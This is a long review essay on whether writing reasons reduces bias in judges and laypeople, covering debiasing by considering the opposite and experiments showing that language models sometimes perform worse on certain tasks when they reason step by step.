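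Finally, reasons can restrain a judge only if some verdicts are harder to justify than others. A rule that compensation must cover lost earnings leaves less room than a rule that it must be reasonable. Katz's experiments give this some support. He asked 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners to apply ambiguous rules, for example whether leaving containers of drinking water in the open counts as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers, others that it was for drug smugglers. Laypeople favoured the more sympathetic party in all four cases and practitioners did so in two, even when their written reasons did not mention the party's identity. People who had to rely on the plain meaning of the rule showed less of this bias than those who considered the lawmaker's intention or the best policy. But how clear people found the rule under each approach did not explain the difference, so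 keeping their attention on the text may have helped more than any narrowing of the possible answers.

### Formal rules and fairness in the single case

For *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on cases in which applying the legal rule leads to a result that seems unfair. They expected that the effort of writing, and the prospect of having to answer for what one has written, would make people follow legal rules more strictly. *Judicial Decision Making*, Bar-Ilan University's description of Katz's research, reports that judges who justified their decisions in writing did lean towards formal legal norms and away from decisions based on fairness.

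Whether this counts as less bias depends on what the judge stopped considering. The bribe in Ms Long's handbag was irrelevant by any standard, so ignoring it was an improvement. The law also told judges to disregard the poor motorcyclist's circumstances, but many people would think that they matter morally. Liu treated full compensation as the considered decision and a reduced award as the product of sympathy, but the reduced award might count as the better judgment in a legal system that gave judges more discretion.

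Suppose a court receives 100 late appeals, and 20 of the people appealing deserve an exception, perhaps because they were in hospital. Judges who give no reasons accept 30 appeals, 15 from people who deserve an exception and 15 from people who are merely likeable. They make 20 errors, wrongly refusing 5 people and wrongly accepting 15. Judges who must write reasons accept only 4 appeals, 2 of them from deserving people. They also make 20 errors, but they wrongly refuse 18 people and wrongly accept 2. A researcher who treats every exception as a mistake would see errors fall from 30 to 4. Someone who cares about deserving cases would see no improvement in the total, and 18 deserving people refused instead of 5.

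Written reasons may favour rules because rules are easy to write about. "The deadline was 1 March and the appeal arrived on 3 March" is one sentence that anyone can check, while a judge who makes an exception has to explain why this hardship counts and others don't. People who list reasons for liking a jam seem to focus on qualities they can easily describe, and Simonson's shoppers preferred a choice they could easily defend. A judge who follows a rule because it is easy to justify has replaced the influence of sympathy with that of ease of justification. This need not be bad, since litigants benefit from predictable decisions, but it still systematically influences the verdict.

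Language models may already judge very formally, even without being asked for reasons. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, using about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and requiring them to give reasons hardly changed their decisions. These models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently.

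### Hypothetical cases without an agreed answer

All these experiments used hypothetical cases. Engel explains that researchers have little choice, because the litigants' welfare is at stake in real trials and courts keep their deliberations secret. The judges in the robbery case spent only a few minutes on a page of facts, and no one went to prison as a result. In real trials, judges have more evidence, more time and more reason to be careful. They may therefore be less biased to begin with, and written reasons would then have less bias to correct. Klerman and Spamann asked 61 American federal judges to decide an ordinary car accident case in 2022, and irrelevant sympathies had no effect on them. Liu, by contrast, deliberately chose close cases, in which a feeling can decide the outcome.

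Liu's judges also all came from one Chinese province and were on a training course, and those in the robbery experiment were 34 years old on average. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it cannot show that older judges, or judges in a system built on precedent, would respond the same way. Katz and Zamir's research at Israeli universities makes it less likely that Liu's results are peculiar to China, although they studied a different effect of reasons.

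A harder problem to overcome is that there is no independent standard for the right decision. The robbery case combines several real ones that Chinese judges decided differently, so there is no agreed sentence for Ms Long. Comparing judges who read about the bribe with judges who did not therefore measures only consistency. In another of Liu's cases, kidnappers' victims kill an innocent person to save themselves, and Chinese law leaves open whether to convict them. Judges who read the arguments in more technical legal language convicted in 19 of 43 cases, while those who read them in plain language convicted in 27 of 39. Liu took the first group's greater leniency as a sign of more careful thought, because killing one person had saved two. A lawyer who thinks that necessity never excuses murder would conclude the opposite.

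## Considering the opposite

In the robbery experiment, some of Liu's judges wrote down what could justify each of the two verdicts, so they had to think about the verdict they went on to reject. This is a form of considering the opposite, which means deliberately looking for arguments against one's own view. The jam tasters only had to list their reasons, so they could have thought about only one side.

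### Considering the opposite compared with trying to be fair

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 people in all, that compared this technique with a plain request to be fair.

One experiment examined how people weigh new evidence on a contested social issue. A supporter of the death penalty might read two studies, one in which executions were associated with fewer murders and one in which they were associated with more. The reader may accept the welcome study and look hard for faults in the other, such as too few states or too short a period. One study on each side should leave the reader's opinion roughly unchanged, but a reader who does this comes away with a sound study in favour and a flawed one against. Considering the opposite here means asking, at each step, whether one would have judged a study's methods the same way if its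 results had supported the other side.

The other experiment concerned how people test a first impression of someone's personality. Suppose someone has heard that a new colleague is outgoing and wants to check. Almost anyone will sound outgoing when asked what they enjoy about parties. Asking the colleague when she prefers to be alone could show that the impression is wrong, and people think of that question more easily if they have first imagined her as shy.

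Lord and colleagues led some participants to consider the opposite, either by explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request for fairness did. The request for fairness made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so eagerness to please does not easily explain the result.

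Lord and colleagues trace the biases to people's failure to think of possibilities at odds with what they currently believe, which Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. On this account, once a person forms a view, facts that support it come to mind more readily than facts against it. The person weighs the facts that have come to mind and reaches a verdict that follows from them. If someone then asks the person to be fair, they can recheck the weighing, find nothing wrong and keep the verdict, because the mistake happened earlier, when the other facts failed to come to mind.

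Suppose there are six equally important facts on each side of a question, and a person recalls five that support their view and one against it. Even if they weigh these fairly, the count is still five to one. If they have to find three more facts against their view, it becomes five to four. Being told to look for opposing facts therefore reduces an imbalance that trying to be fair would leave unchanged.

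General instructions have failed against other biases too. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes earlier work in which neither urging people to work harder nor explicitly warning them reduced this bias. Having people write a short explanation of an outcome that had not happened greatly reduced it. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a study in which participants who knew the outcome decided whether a city had been legally negligent. Telling them to avoid hindsight bias made no difference, and 56% found the city negligent.

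### Confidence in an answer

Koriat and colleagues were studying overconfidence. In earlier research with general-knowledge questions, answers that people called 90% certain were right only about 75% of the time, and answers they called completely certain were right only about 80% of the time. They suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it.

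In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. For a second set of questions, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer. In the second experiment, 200 other volunteers answered some questions without giving reasons. For the rest, they chose an answer, wrote down reasons, and then stated their confidence. Some wrote the best reason for their choice, some the best reason against it, and some both. The table shows the results. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers.

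| What people wrote | Correct, without writing | Correct, with writing | Overconfidence, without writing | Overconfidence, with writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% | 66.9% | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for their choice | 62.4% | 62.2% | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against their choice | 63.8% | 65.3% | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% | 64.6% | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

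When people wrote a reason for their choice, almost nothing changed, presumably because they had already thought of it. This is also evidence that practice or extra effort did not cause the improvement in the other groups, since everyone first answered without writing reasons, and the people who wrote supporting reasons also put in extra effort.

The improvement was mostly in confidence. Listing all the reasons raised the share of correct answers by four points, which could easily be chance. The main measure was calibration, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. If people are right 75% of the time when they say 90%, the gap is 0.15 and its square is 0.0225. In the first experiment, the average was 0.022 without reasons and 0.005 with them, so the typical gap shrank from about 15 points to about 7.

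In the second experiment, only the people who wrote a reason against their choice improved by a statistically significant amount, from 0.015 to 0.009. But the people who wrote one reason of each kind had the same drop, from 0.012 to 0.006. So a supporting reason alone fairly clearly does nothing, but the evidence that an opposing reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one is much weaker. Koriat and colleagues also tested 44 people who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

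The researchers suggest that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to start the one-sided search, which would explain these failures. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. For example, if someone picks ancient Rome because the name sounds Latin, "but I'm not sure it is Latin" weakens that reason without giving any reason to pick India.

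People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 volunteers who had to write a reason against their choice, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons supporting it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The improvement was still significant when those 11 were included.

The volunteers who listed all their reasons also rated how strong each one was. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. So people wrote down the opposing reasons but ignored how strong they were. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for opposing reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still judge which of their answers are more likely to be right by the supporting reasons alone. Similarly, Hoffmann's participants became less sure when they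 explained their guesses about the bugs, but judged no better.

### The price of a used car

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune. They then made their own estimates, which averaged 45% for people who saw 65 and 25% for people who saw 10. In a 1996 study by Wilson, Houston and colleagues, neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning that described the direction of the bias weakened anchoring.

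Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring by the facts that come to mind. When people have to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they consider whether it could cost 40,000. They think of Mercedes and BMWs, and still have these cars in mind when they make their own estimate. If this is right, thinking of reasons why the number is wrong should bring other facts to mind and weaken the anchor's effect.

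To test this on experts, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He said that his girlfriend had dented the car and that he wanted to know whether it was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. He told half of the experts that a friend disagreed with his figure and asked them for arguments against it. Then he asked all of them what they thought the car was worth.

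| Figure the owner mentioned | Estimate, no arguments | Estimate after arguing against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference between the estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

Even with the car in front of them, the experts gave estimates about 1,000 marks apart depending on the figure its owner had mentioned. Arguing against that figure reduced the difference by two thirds. But with only 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20 marks to more than the whole difference.

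Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the experts were just being polite. A mechanic who thinks a customer's figure is much too high may be reluctant to say so, and the question about the friend makes it acceptable to disagree. But politeness would not stop anyone from naming a price above the customer's figure, so making disagreement acceptable should not have affected the experts who heard the low figure. Among those experts, the ones who argued against the figure still gave estimates 263 marks higher, on average, than the ones who did not. The influence of the friend's opinion is harder to rule out, because it pointed in the same direction as the arguments and the experts may have given it some weight.

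The experiment is also better evidence about consistency than about accuracy. An independent valuer had estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. If the experts had the lower price in mind, arguing against the owner's figure brought both groups closer to the correct answer. If they had the higher price in mind, it brought the group that heard 2,800 closer but moved the group that heard 5,000 further away.

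### Arguments that correct and arguments that push

In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students at Würzburg to estimate how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate, the students compared the probability with either 20% or 80%. They had been told that a device like a wheel of fortune picked these numbers. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

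Without arguments, students' estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after they saw 80% than after they saw 20%. The difference was 0.77 with arguments that the event would happen and 0.41 with arguments that it would not. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these three differences. Arguments in favour raised estimates to 0.51 standard deviations above the average, and arguments against lowered them to 0.46 below it, whichever number the students had seen.

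So the arguments shifted students' estimates in the direction they argued, but did not remove the anchor's effect. In this experiment, the arguments had the stronger effect when the two were opposed. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below the average, while those who saw 20% and argued for it gave estimates 0.12 standard deviations above it.

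Mussweiler and colleagues see an advantage in the method because people can use it without knowing the size or direction of the bias. Someone who corrects an estimate by adding or subtracting has to know both. But if arguments push estimates, the size of the correction depends on how many arguments the person finds and how convincing they are, so it need not match the size of the bias. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if the person was not biased.

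Arguing against the current favourite should therefore help a judge choosing between two answers when a cue created the preference, but it may do harm when the favourite is better. The judge can't tell from the instruction which case applies. An instruction to argue for both answers, such as Liu's, is more neutral, although Koriat and colleagues' results suggest that people may write the opposing argument half-heartedly.

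### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect of an anchor at 0.825 standard deviations. This means the average person who sees a high number gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people who see a low one. The effect stays large after correcting for unpublished studies, but it varies greatly between experiments. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, and when researchers offered incentives or tried to reduce the bias. The car experiment fits this pattern, but the 1996 experiment does not, because the prize failed to reduce the effect.

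This supports the claim that people can resist anchors under some conditions, but it gives no figure for considering the opposite alone. Individual experiments suggest that the effect varies widely. The technique removed about two thirds of the anchor's effect on the car experts. It removed about two thirds of overconfidence when people listed all their reasons, and about a third when they wrote down one opposing reason. Larger tests of brief instructions are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the car experiment, which had 15 experts per group. A short, inexpensive version also reduced anchoring in a survey experiment on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, though its effect seemed to depend on the context.

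### When people have to find ten arguments

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker predicted in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people would judge worse when asked for many opposing arguments than when asked for a few, even though they would have more to consider. Finding two arguments is easy, but finding ten is hard, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that few good arguments exist.

Students read a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some did not learn the outcome. Those who knew the outcome had to list two or ten ways the other side might have won, except for one group in the second experiment, which listed nothing. These are the probabilities that students gave to the outcome they had read about. In the first experiment, students rated the opposite outcome, so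 its figures are 100% minus their ratings.

| | Not told who won | Told, listed nothing | Told, asked for two | Told, asked for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised the probability students gave it by 10 points, which is the usual hindsight bias. Having to think of ten ways the other side could have won raised it by another 10. Students asked for ten ways rated the difficulty of the task 6 out of 7, while those asked for two rated it 3. The harder students found the task, the more probable they thought the actual outcome.

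The experiment provides less support for short lists. The probability fell from 58% to 54% when students listed two thoughts, a difference that could be due to chance. These students showed no clear hindsight bias, but it isn't clear that listing the thoughts reduced it.

A later study, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people for 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Asking for 12 again increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, who tended to become less biased. This supports the idea that the effect depends on how people interpret the difficulty. It is sometimes reasonable to infer from the difficulty that the outcome was likely, as when a military historian searches hard for ways the British could have lost the war in Nepal and finds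 none. For a student who has read only one paragraph about the war, the difficulty mostly reflects how little she knows about Nepal.

There is serious reason for caution about these results. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that Sanna left the University of Michigan after another scientist found his data statistically implausible. Stanford's *Lawrence Sanna* lists 2012 press reports of his resignation and reports of further retractions in 2013. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) objects to the continued use of his data and counts nine results from his papers in one meta-analysis of the effects of ease of recall. This doesn't show that the Gurkha data are unsound, but the finding needs replication by researchers with no connection to him.

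Like Sanna's work, a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues supports the idea that people draw conclusions from how hard it is to think of something. They asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall 12 rated themselves as less assertive, although they had more examples in mind. The pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on distracting background music.

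Koriat and colleagues' experiments fit this account only partly. Volunteers who listed every reason they could think of improved the most, but they had no quota and stopped at about three reasons per question, so they may never have felt that they were failing. The results for people who wrote one reason against their choice are harder to explain. They found the task difficult, and their confidence should have risen if difficulty always made people surer of their first view, but it fell slightly.

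### Swedish judges give reasons for and against

Most of these experiments used students or volunteers. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the technique on serving judges. They sent a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, of whom 239 professional and 372 lay judges answered.

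The questionnaire described a man on trial for beating someone up outside a cinema in Malmö. He said he had acted in self-defence. One witness, Tony T, had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges rated how much this conviction counted against his credibility: not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly. Some of them first had to write reasons why it would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not. A judge might write that Tony T had few inhibitions about breaking the law, and then that his crimes had nothing to do with what he saw at the cinema.

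The instruction made little difference. Among professional judges, 79% of those who wrote reasons gave the conviction no weight, compared with 76% of those who did not. Among lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%. Zenker and colleagues estimated the probability that writing reasons led judges to give the conviction less weight at 87% for professional judges, which they call weak evidence, and 38% for lay judges.

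One result hints at a larger effect. All seven of the professional judges who thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness were in the group that wrote no reasons. If writing reasons made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 40 times. But seven is a small number, and the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Only 96 professional judges returned the questionnaire with reasons, against 143 without. The researchers suspect that judges short of time were less likely to reply, and those judges may also be more likely to give a conviction too much weight. The researchers also excluded anyone who was told to write reasons but wrote none.

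The case also left little to correct, since three quarters of the professional judges gave the conviction no weight even without writing anything. In Liu's robbery case, by contrast, the bribe added more than a year to the average sentence when judges decided directly. The Swedish researchers also left open whether the conviction was relevant. They counted its influence as a bias only if the judges who wrote reasons gave it significantly less weight than those who did not, so the experiment could show that writing changed the judges' decisions but not that it brought them closer to the right answer.

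Detecting a small effect reliably would take a much larger sample, but the 239 professional judges who replied are already more than a third of those at Sweden's municipal courts. Zenker and colleagues therefore call on research groups elsewhere to contribute samples of judges.

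## Language models on six tasks where thinking makes people worse

Psychologists have found several tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. If language models do worse on the same tasks, these experiments are a cheap guide to when a model should answer without reasoning first. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this idea on six tasks. (The first author, Ryan Liu, is not the Liu who experimented on Chinese judges.)

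The researchers gave models the same problems in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with only the answer. In the other, the model was asked to reason first, often with the phrase "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, always reasons before it answers, so they compared its answers with GPT-4o's direct answers. Three models took all six tasks. In the table, the first figure is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

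| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, correct | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Face recognition, correct | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Labels with exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Logical inconsistency, correct (one of three sets) | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
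| Tilting glasses, correct | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing an apartment, correct (medium difficulty) | 57% → 56% | 62% → 72% | 57% → 58% |

### Grammars, faces and exceptions

An artificial grammar is a network of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to end and writing down the letters produces a valid string. After reading some valid strings, people can often tell whether a new one is valid without being able to say how they know. In a 1993 study, people who had to put their thoughts into words did worse at this, though some studies have found no harm when people deliberately looked for the rules.

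Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they gave the models 15 valid strings and asked them to judge 44 new ones, half of which contained a wrong letter. Reasoning cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the seven other models that answered both ways, six also lost accuracy, by about 2 to 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. On 440 of the problems, o1-preview scored 57.7%, which is 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers. Most of that gap probably comes from the reasoning rather than other differences between the two models, because GPT-4o also fell to 62.5% on 440 problems when it reasoned.

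One of GPT-4o's failures shows how this happens. The valid strings included FDXDC, DGUMQR and DGUMUMR, and the new string was DGBDQC. GPT-4o wrote that all the valid strings had seven letters, and rejected the new one because it had six. Only six of the 15 valid strings had seven letters. The new string was valid, and there was good evidence for this, since every pair of neighbouring letters in it also occurs in at least one of the 15.

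Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of letters raised its accuracy only to 68.4%. Having it write five lines of reasoning and vote for the best one raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The harm from reasoning remained in simpler grammars with four or five nodes instead of six. It disappeared only with three nodes, where GPT-4o made no mistakes with or without reasoning.

The face task is based on the verbal overshadowing experiment, in which 38% of people who had described a bank robber picked him out of eight faces, compared with 64% of those who had not. Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems, each with two pictures of the same invented person and four pictures of other people who fitted the same description, including hair type. The model received one picture of the person and had to find the other among five candidates.

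All six models did worse with reasoning, by 2 to 14.4 points, although the smallest drop could be chance. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their results mean little. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell with reasoning, from 72% to 62%, when it only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person, but that test had just 100 problems, too few to rule out chance.

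Interference between two memories may explain why people do worse, but it cannot explain the models' errors, because the first picture was still in the prompt when they answered. The models more likely relied on whatever they could name. In one failure, GPT-4o chose the wrong person because two pictures showed "the same ear shape and hairstyle", although all the candidates were supposed to have the same kind of hair.

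*Modal Aphasia* (2025) supports the idea that a model can hold visual information that it can't put into words. The paper trained models to draw invented people from their names. The portraits were accurate, but when the same models were asked to describe a person's eye colour or hairstyle, their answers were close to random guesses. The models had learned these people in training, so this is only indirect evidence about comparing pictures in a prompt.

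The third task is learning labels when a tempting rule has exceptions. People who have to explain why things belong to a category look for a simple rule, and learn more slowly if the rule doesn't always hold. Liu and colleagues gave models ten vehicles that belonged to class A or class B. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles", matched the class for about eight of the ten. Three features were irrelevant, and the licence plate was different for every vehicle. The model guessed each vehicle's class, was told whether it was right, and went through the list again until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes.

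All earlier guesses and corrections stayed in the prompt, so after one pass the model could look up each plate. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. The second figure understates the harm because the researchers stopped at 15 passes. Even at the end, GPT-4o with reasoning got about eight in ten vehicles right, the same score as following the climate rule. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up yet.

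Unlike with the grammars, a hint could remove the harm completely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the plate and check whether it had seen it before, it labelled every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. So GPT-4o could use the plates when it reasoned, but by default it looked for a general rule. The human experiment differed slightly, since people explained each label after learning it, while the models reasoned before guessing.

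### Logic, glasses and apartments

On the other three tasks, thinking in words makes people perform worse but did not consistently do so for models. In one, people who first explained how two contradictory statements could both be true became worse at noticing the contradiction. For example, "If Ann is at the beach, then it is always the case that she is happy" contradicts "Ann is at the beach, but it is not the case that she is happy". The first statement does not contradict "It is not the case that Ann is happy", because she may be somewhere else.

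Liu and colleagues built 3,216 such questions from existing collections of sentences and 100 pairs written by GPT-4o. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 52% to 94% on the two larger sets and from 51% to 74% on the third. The researchers explain that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas the models' training texts included many logical puzzles that the models could draw on while reasoning.

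This does not explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data presumably also included such puzzles, lost 4 to 8 points on the larger sets. The models' accuracy when answering directly may explain it better. GPT-4o's direct answers were hardly better than coin flips, so its accuracy had little room to fall, while Gemini's were right about 70% of the time. This fits Hogarth's trade-off, in which reasoning harms people whose first impressions are already good.

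In the glass-tilting task, people see a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape. They judge how full the second glass should be for the water to reach both rims when the glasses are tilted to the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Liu and colleagues gave five models 100 problems and had them choose among four marks instead of drawing the water level. Accuracy was 35–42% without reasoning and 31–40% with it, and no difference was significant.

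They suggest that models have no experience of moving things, so reasoning cannot displace a skill they lack. But the problem has a short verbal solution. If both glasses are at least half full, the distance from the water to the rim should grow in proportion to the width. Suppose both are 4 units tall and the first is 2 wide and filled to 3, which leaves 1 unit to the rim. If the second is 3 wide, it needs 1.5 units, so the water should stand at 2.5. This reasoning could have helped, but the models would have had to measure the drawing first. With 100 problems, the experiment may also have been too small to detect losses of several points, such as the 8 points that the weakest model lost.

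The last task is choosing an apartment, on which Dijksterhuis found that distracted people did better than those who deliberated. Liu and colleagues described four apartments by 80 features each, more than six times as many as in the original. Reasoning helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 to 14 points and Claude 3 Opus by 1 to 15, depending on how close the apartments were in quality. GPT-4o's results changed little, except for a gain of 7 points on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but only because it often failed to return an answer.

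They attribute this to memory. People in the original experiment saw each statement briefly and then had to choose from what they remembered. A model has every statement in its prompt and can refer back to any of them while it writes, so the task becomes a long sum. This fits the success of the note-takers in Thorsteinson and Withrow's car experiment.

But the prompt also stated how much the tenant liked or disliked each quality. People have to come up with such weights themselves, and that may be where their reasoning goes wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the models' advantage came from rereading and how much from having the weights.

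### Do human failures predict model failures?

Three clear harms in six tasks could be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues compared their results with a broader set. Sprague and colleagues had earlier measured the effect of reasoning in 378 combinations of models and tasks, from mathematics to common sense. Liu and colleagues had 50 such measurements, so they drew 50 at random from the 378, averaged the effects, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average loss of accuracy as their own results. Only 11 draws had at least as many measurements in which reasoning lowered accuracy as theirs did.

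These probabilities overstate the evidence because the 50 measurements are not independent. Nine come from the grammar task, and if models share a weakness on that task, testing nine models instead of one adds little evidence about whether human failures predict model failures. In the published results, reasoning lowered performance in 17 of 18 measurements on the first three tasks and in 13 of 32 on the others, and Llama's missing answers account for three of the 13. The test shows that the six tasks are, on the whole, worse for reasoning than a typical benchmark, but it does not show that reasoning would probably harm models on a seventh task where thinking harms people.

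The researchers also raise an objection to their own explanations. They had to change each task to run it on models at scale, and these changes could have removed the harm from deliberating. They acknowledge that their version of the apartment task favours models, because a model can reread the statements and a person cannot. A model with limited memory might do worse when it deliberated, as people seem to. They decided against hiding some of the statements to imitate forgetting, because this might not resemble how people forget.

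The same objection applies to the cases where reasoning did harm. The models could still see the first face, so the experiment on models did not test memory, which was the subject of the human experiment. The models' failure resembles the human one but may have a different cause.

None of the six tasks involved judging someone else's answer. A judge comparing two essays can reread both, as in the apartment task, but may have to recognise a quality that is hard to describe, as in the face task. The human results alone don't show which matters more. The models date from 2024, and all except o1-preview reasoned only because a prompt asked them to. Newer models learned to reason during training, which might have fixed the problem.

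### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still do worse with reasoning on some tasks, including some that resemble the grammar and vehicle tasks. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short records of games and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were unusual, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, were right 55–65% of the time, while models with it, such as o3, were right less than 25% of the time.

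Model size may explain part of this gap, since three of the four reasoning models were small versions compared with larger models. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also judged whether each model had found the right rule.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, in which each reasoning step moves the current answer towards the truth but adds an error of its own. In its simplest form, for a single number, the expected squared error changes at each step like this:

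new error = (1 − γα)² × old error + γ²σ²

Here α is how well the step addresses the question, γ is how far the answer moves in response, and σ² is the variance of the mistakes made along the way. With α = γ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the new error is 0.5625 times the old one plus 0.25. An initial error of 4 falls to 2.5 after one step and 1.66 after two, while an initial error of 0.1 rises to 0.31 and then 0.42. Both approach 0.57, so reasoning helps only when the initial error is above that value.

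Jin and colleagues go further and argue that the error falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. The error never follows this pattern in the simple version, so their claim depends on a further term for how much the quality of the steps varies. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

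The evidence on artificial languages is more mixed. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three classic human experiments with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. o3-mini behaved much more like human adults than GPT-4o did when forming plurals for invented nouns. But it did worse at judging sentences in a small invented language, rejecting nearly all of them, including the correct ones. According to its explanation, it compared each sentence with the examples and treated anything that did not match exactly as wrong. By contrast, GPT-4o's reasoning failed on the vehicles because it applied a rule when it should have looked up examples.

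Irrelevant information can also reduce a model's accuracy more when the model reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models questions like "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?", with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities inserted before the final question. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90%, or to about 80% when the distractions were computer code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less.

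When models predicted grades, longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible features that did not predict the grades, although a few worked examples largely corrected this. This error resembles the dilution effect in people who expect to justify a prediction.

The result for Claude Opus 4 is fairly convincing because the researchers varied how much reasoning they asked for. The largest drop, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1, is less convincing. It appeared only when they sampled five replies to each question and sorted them by length, and a model may write more because it is already going wrong. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not hurt performance.

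Results also vary between tests of the same ability. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three tests of working out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. On the third test, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered its accuracy from 84% to 69%.

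The experiment's limit on reply length may have caused some of these failures by cutting replies off before they reached an answer. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that models write) wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on this test cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

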